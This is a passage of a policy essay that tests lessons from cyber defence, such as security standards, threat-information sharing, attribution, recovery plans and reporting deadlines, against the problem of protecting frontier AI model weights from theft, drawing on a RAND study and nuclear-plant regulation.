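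Denial loses one of its benefits for frontier AI, though. Many hackers who meet strong defences move on to another target. That suits a bank, and the country loses little if they steal something less valuable instead. But a spy who gives up on one frontier developer can try another with a near-equal model.

### Companies underinvest in security that protects other people

Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion. A security programme would cost $1 billion a year and cut the yearly chance of theft from 15% to 5%. It would prevent an expected loss of $5 billion a year, but only $500 million of that would be the developer's own. A developer that looked only at its own accounts would turn the programme down, although it is worth five times its cost. (All these figures are invented.)

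Electricity companies had a similar problem. In 1965 a power failure that began in Ontario cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the United States. The industry set up a body to write reliability standards, but these were voluntary and some companies didn't follow them. Congress made such standards mandatory in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout.

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked at how American industries have dealt with this problem. They say they studied seven sets of security rules, but they list eight, which cover chemical plants, the power grid, nuclear reactors, classified work, other defence contracts, cloud services for the government, health records and payment cards. In early 2025 they also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, relatively few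 of whom worked for an AI developer at the time.

The study could not establish which rules produce the best security, because there is too little public data on how secure the companies are. It is more useful on why companies do or don't comply. The rules that worked had a body with enough authority and staff to run them, clear requirements, independent checks, and consequences for companies that failed. Where one of these was weak, compliance suffered:

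- *Authority and staff.* The number of investigators enforcing the health privacy rules fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while breaches and complaints rose. At one point there were only 60, for more than a million organisations.
- *Requirements.* The chemical rules set 18 goals and let each plant decide how to meet them. This was sensible, since a fence may suit a factory but not a university laboratory. But officials left their cybersecurity guidance unchanged for more than a decade, and Congress let the whole programme lapse in 2023.
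- *Independent checks.* The Pentagon used to let contractors certify their own security. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found contractors without basic protections such as a second login check. Many contractors now need an outside assessment.
- *Consequences.* Regulators seldom used their harshest penalties. They usually gave a company a deadline to fix the problem, and kept fines or the loss of a licence for serious or repeated failures.

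The lesson from cyber defence about independent checks matters most for AI, because outsiders currently have to rely on developers' own claims about how well they protect their model weights.

Mitch and colleagues set out four options for developers. Congress could require security standards for every developer of high-risk models. The government could buy only from developers that meet its standards. An industry body could certify its members. Or the government could help developers with intelligence, staff vetting and security testing, without imposing common standards. They do not choose between these options, but suggest that strict rules make sense if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and lighter ones if the danger is more modest.

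The arithmetic of theft gives a reason to prefer the law, which is the only option that covers everyone. Take four developers with near-equal models, each with a 5% yearly chance of losing its weights. If three join a strict voluntary scheme and cut their risk to 1%, while the fourth stays out, the chance of at least one theft is still 7.8%. A weaker standard that brought all four down to 2% would do just as well. And the voluntary scheme would probably do worse than this, because a thief would concentrate on the developer that stayed out. (The White House Accord is voluntary too.)

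The study's sketch of such a law puts the strictest duties on developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. These developers would have to plan for attacks by foreign states, and government hackers would test their defences. The regulator would need to keep lowering the threshold. If training efficiency kept doubling every eight months, after two years a developer could train an equally good model with an eighth of the calculations and escape the strictest duties.

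The fines may also be too small. In the sketch, the fine for the worst violations is $10 million plus perhaps $5 million a day, capped at a share of revenue, such as 2%. In the example above, the security programme costs the developer $500 million a year more than it saves. With a 2% cap, any developer with revenue below $25 billion would lose less money by paying the fines. The regulator could also suspend training until the developer fixed the problem, which would be much harder to treat as a business expense.

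### Where a nuclear operator's duty ends

None of this settles how strong an attacker a private company should have to resist, a question nuclear regulators have had to answer for decades.

The owner of an American nuclear power plant must defend it against a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that its guards and systems must be able to stop. The public version includes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, automatic weapons, bombs in vehicles or boats, help from an insider, and cyberattacks. The number of attackers is secret. At least once every three years, a mock attack force tests the guards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose threats it thought a private security force could reasonably be expected to handle.

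A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.13, excuses the owner from anything beyond that. An applicant for a reactor licence does not have to include features specifically to protect against attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The rule dates from 1967, five years after the Cuban missile crisis. A Florida utility wanted to build reactors at Turkey Point, south of Miami, and an opponent argued that the design should account for an attack from Cuba. The regulator answered that defending the country against foreign enemies was the government's job. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1968.

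The line between what nuclear plants and the government must each defend against has since needed adjusting. After the attacks of September 2001, critics wanted plants to be able to stop a hijacked airliner. In 2007 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission left that to airport security and the armed forces. Two years later it decided that the designers of new reactors must at least limit the damage from a crash.

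If a regulator copied 10 CFR 50.13 for AI, the rule would excuse developers from planning for the attacker they most expect. It would also be hard to apply. A bomber is easy to attribute to a state, but a security team that finds an intruder using a stolen password may not know for months who sent them, and the intruder could have taken the weights by then.

It would make more sense to divide responsibility for defence by the method of attack than by who is behind it. A company can't shoot down missiles, but it can make passwords harder to steal, whether the thief is a criminal or a spy.

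| Attack | Who must prepare for it at a nuclear plant? | Who should prepare for it at an AI developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals, or a dishonest employee | The operator | The developer |
| A foreign intelligence service's routine break-ins | The operator, if the attack is within the defined threat | The developer |
| A state's highest-priority operation, such as tampering with chips before delivery | The government | The developer and the government together |
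| Missiles or bombers | The government | The government |

The developer would have to reach RAND's security level 4 by itself and would get help to reach level 5. The government would also have to revise the defined threat much more often than it does for reactors, perhaps every year, because AI keeps making attackers more capable.

The government can offer some help. Mitch and colleagues point out that government security testers can use classified intelligence to imitate a particular country's hackers. One team from CISA, the government's cyber defence agency, spent eight months testing a single federal agency, whereas commercial tests typically last two or three months. The government could also check a developer's staff for links to foreign intelligence. When chemical plants screened workers and visitors against the terrorist watchlist, they found at least ten people with suspected links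 to terrorism. But CISA cut its testing staff in 2025, and only American citizens can get full security clearances, though a simpler background check might also cover foreign researchers.

Nuclear operators pay for their own guards, and their fees cover most of the regulator's budget. They can often pass these costs on to electricity customers. Developers could do the same with their customers, provided the rule applied to all their competitors.

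Gekker and colleagues want public money for protection that a developer can't justify commercially. Some of them work for Irregular, and they disclose that it sells related services and could profit. In the example above, a subsidy of a little over $500 million a year would make the security programme worthwhile for the developer without any new rule. But taxpayers would be paying some of the world's richest companies to reduce a risk those companies created, and a developer could hold back its own spending in the hope of a larger subsidy. It seems fairer for developers to pay for all protection up to the level of the defined threat, and for the government to pay for the intelligence, testing and vetting that only it can provide.

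Another idea worth borrowing comes from nuclear law. If an accident at one reactor causes more damage than its insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must help pay, by more than $150 million per reactor if necessary. This gives each owner a reason to worry about the most careless one. A similar pool might make AI developers care about each other's security. It would be harder to run, because victims of a reactor accident can show what they lost, while the harm from a stolen model may be secret or impossible to price.

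### Would strict rules slow developers and keep out small firms?

Security rules do hurt small companies. Many American firms with fewer than 50 employees say that the requirements for defence work are a serious barrier, and some have given up on it. Larger firms complain about duplicate rules. Geller (2026), in *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*, reports that representatives of three critical infrastructure sectors said conflicting and redundant rules made their jobs much harder.

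Very few small firms would face the strictest duties, because training a frontier model is so expensive. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model has no frontier weights to guard. The firms most at risk of exclusion are those trying to catch up with the leaders, and duties that increase with model size would give them time to adjust. Because there are so few frontier developers, one regulator could get to know each of them well, which would help reduce duplication. But a federal rule merely added to state, European and Pentagon requirements would repeat the duplication that other industries complain about.

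Open-weight models complicate this because there is no point in guarding weights that anyone can download. A strict security rule might therefore tempt a developer to publish its model instead of protecting it. Whether developers should be free to publish their most capable models is a separate question, but a security law that left it open would have a large loophole.

The objection about speed is harder to dismiss. Suppose a theft would wipe out a seven-month lead, and strict rules cut the yearly chance of theft from 15% to 5%, as before. The rules would save an average of 0.7 months of lead a year. If they slowed research by more than about 6%, the developer would lose more time than the rules saved. Shielded rooms and restrictions on foreign staff could easily slow it that much. The calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model, which is the main reason for the rules.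 Still, a regulator that cares about the country's lead should start with measures that barely affect researchers, such as limits on outbound data, and reserve the most disruptive ones for models whose theft would be very dangerous.

The underlying lesson still holds, and the reason to act on it is stronger than in most industries, because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people other than its developer.

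### Shared threat intelligence helps if firms trust the recipient

In December 2020 the security firm FireEye announced that hackers had broken into its network. It found that they had got in through an update to SolarWinds, a program for managing networks. The same Russian operation had reached nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, and few of them had noticed before FireEye's decision to disclose its breach alerted them.

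Mitch and colleagues describe how sharing threat information could work for AI. An intelligence agency learns of a campaign of fake emails aimed at developers and writes a warning that doesn't reveal its source. One lead agency passes the warning to the developers, who search their networks for signs of the campaign and report back, even if they find nothing. The lead agency then removes the companies' names and returns the combined results to the intelligence agency, which learns how far the campaign has spread.

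Interviewees said that government warnings were often not relevant or specific enough to act on, and that too many agencies were involved. One said the government mostly shares technical details that companies can get themselves, and says too little about what rival states are trying to do.

A company that shares information also takes legal risks. Customers may sue, journalists may request the documents, and competitors that exchange information may break antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks. It also restricts how regulators can use what companies share, as Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* explains.

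This protection has become unreliable. Congress let the law expire on September 30, 2025, restored it in November, and has since extended it a few months at a time. It now expires on December 11, 2026. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the law for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't accept a long renewal without new limits on the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, which he accuses of threatening free speech. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) cites a security executive who says that some organisations stopped sharing altogether during the 2025 lapse.

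Plans for a centre where AI developers could share information about threats are also unfinished. The White House proposed one in its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with a group inside the technology industry's existing centre. They would do this only if developers clearly want it, because companies have ignored several earlier government schemes. Some developers already exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that announced a sharing agreement in March 2025.

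Sharing should be easier among so few developers, but trusting the government is harder. The June 2026 order against Anthropic followed concerns Amazon had raised about jailbreaking. A developer that finds a new jailbreak in its own model may now wonder whether telling officials will help it fix the problem or get the model withdrawn. It isn't clear that the 2015 law covers such a report, and Mitch and colleagues want Congress to extend it explicitly to AI-specific flaws.

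So this lesson still holds, but the office that receives developers' reports should be separate from the one that decides whether they may release a model, and should pass on only what is needed to prevent serious harm.

### Private firms can attribute attacks

In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant traced break-ins at 141 organisations to a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. The following year American prosecutors charged five officers from the same unit. Mandiant could trace the break-ins because it had investigated so many of them and could compare the tools and internet addresses used in each. It could also publish its evidence without exposing a spy.

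Developers have a similar advantage when someone misuses a model on their servers, as Anthropic's investigations showed. They lose it if a spy copies the weights and runs the model elsewhere. Like Sony, they then need a government with better sources.

A developer is also a less independent investigator than Mandiant was. It may gain from blaming a Chinese competitor, and it has a reason not to investigate thoroughly when its own model might be responsible. After the July break-in, Hugging Face had to rely on OpenAI to come forward.

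The lesson about private attribution therefore still applies, with a change. Developers should give outside investigators enough technical evidence to check the developers' claims, and should keep records of what their models do during tests. Neither would cost much compared with training a model.

### Recovery plans limit the damage

The shipping company Maersk lost almost its entire computer network to the NotPetya malware in 2017. It reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. The malware had wiped the servers that controlled access to the network everywhere except in Ghana, where, by luck, a power cut had disconnected one of them, so Maersk could rebuild from that copy.

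A developer can prepare for an interruption in much the same way. It can keep copies of a model in several places and arrange in advance to rent computing power from another company. Recovering from corrupted training data is harder, because the damage may go unnoticed for months and the saved copies may contain it too. The developer then has to work out when the tampering began and return to an earlier copy, losing everything it has done since.

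The lesson fails for stolen weights because a backup does nothing about the thief's copy. The developer can only try to reduce what the thief gains. It could give the makers of important software early use of the same model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The government could try to stop the thief from getting more chips. Both depend on the developer quickly telling others about the theft, which a company worried about its reputation may not want to do.

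Reporting rules are uneven. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury, and by the time anyone could show that, the warning would be of little use. From 2027, New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is better suited to theft, since its signatories commit to reporting stolen weights within five days of finding out, but signing is voluntary and Meta refused.

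Mitch and colleagues sketch a law that would require developers to report significant break-ins and data thefts within 72 hours. That seems a reasonable minimum standard for theft of model weights. If a thief needs about a month to get a stolen model running, a 72-hour limit would leave defenders most of that month to prepare, while a 15-day limit would leave them only half. A faster, confidential report of a suspected theft would help more, as long as developers weren't penalised for false alarms.

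### Vague thresholds keep options open but invite probing

Governments seldom announce exactly which cyberattacks would make them retaliate. Vagueness lets a president respond to an attack that nobody foresaw, or hold back without breaking a promise. But rivals can also exploit it to test how much they can do without provoking retaliation. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. The agencies believed it was preparing to disrupt those networks in a crisis. Because it had not yet disrupted them, it was never obvious that it had done enough to justify retaliation.

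Naming specific targets as off limits can also cause problems. In June 2021 President Biden gave President Putin a list of sixteen kinds of infrastructure that Russia should not attack, which could imply that attacks on anything else were acceptable. About two weeks later, a Russian-speaking gang used one company's software to lock the computers of around a thousand businesses. No one has shown that Russia ordered the attack, so the list gave Washington no clear reason to retaliate.

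Probing is more dangerous when the target is an AI developer. An intruder in a power company's network may do no harm for years, which gives defenders time to find and remove them. A spy who is only testing a developer's defences may get far enough to steal the model weights. If each attempt had a 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in twenty independent attempts would be about 46%. A government that waits to see how serious the probing becomes may not act until after the weights have been stolen.

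When the United States declares a policy on attacks against AI developers, it should follow the lesson from cyber defence and name the offences but leave the penalty open. It should adapt that lesson by also treating a foreign state's presence in the systems that hold the model weights as a serious offence, without waiting for proof that anything was taken.

### The verdicts

| Lesson from cyber defence | Verdict for AI developers | Reason, or change needed |
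|---|---|---|
| Denial does more than punishment | Holds | Nobody can punish a theft that goes unnoticed |
| Companies underinvest in security that protects other people | Holds | Most of the harm from a stolen model falls on others, so the standard should cover every frontier developer |
| Shared threat intelligence helps if firms trust the recipient and have legal cover | Holds with a change | Separate the office that receives reports from the one that controls releases |
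| Private firms can attribute attacks | Holds with a change | Let outsiders check the evidence, and rely on the government to trace stolen weights |
| Recovery plans limit damage | Holds for interrupted services, fails for stolen weights | After a theft, warn others quickly |
| Vague retaliation thresholds keep options open but invite probing | Holds with a change | Name the offences and leave the penalty open |
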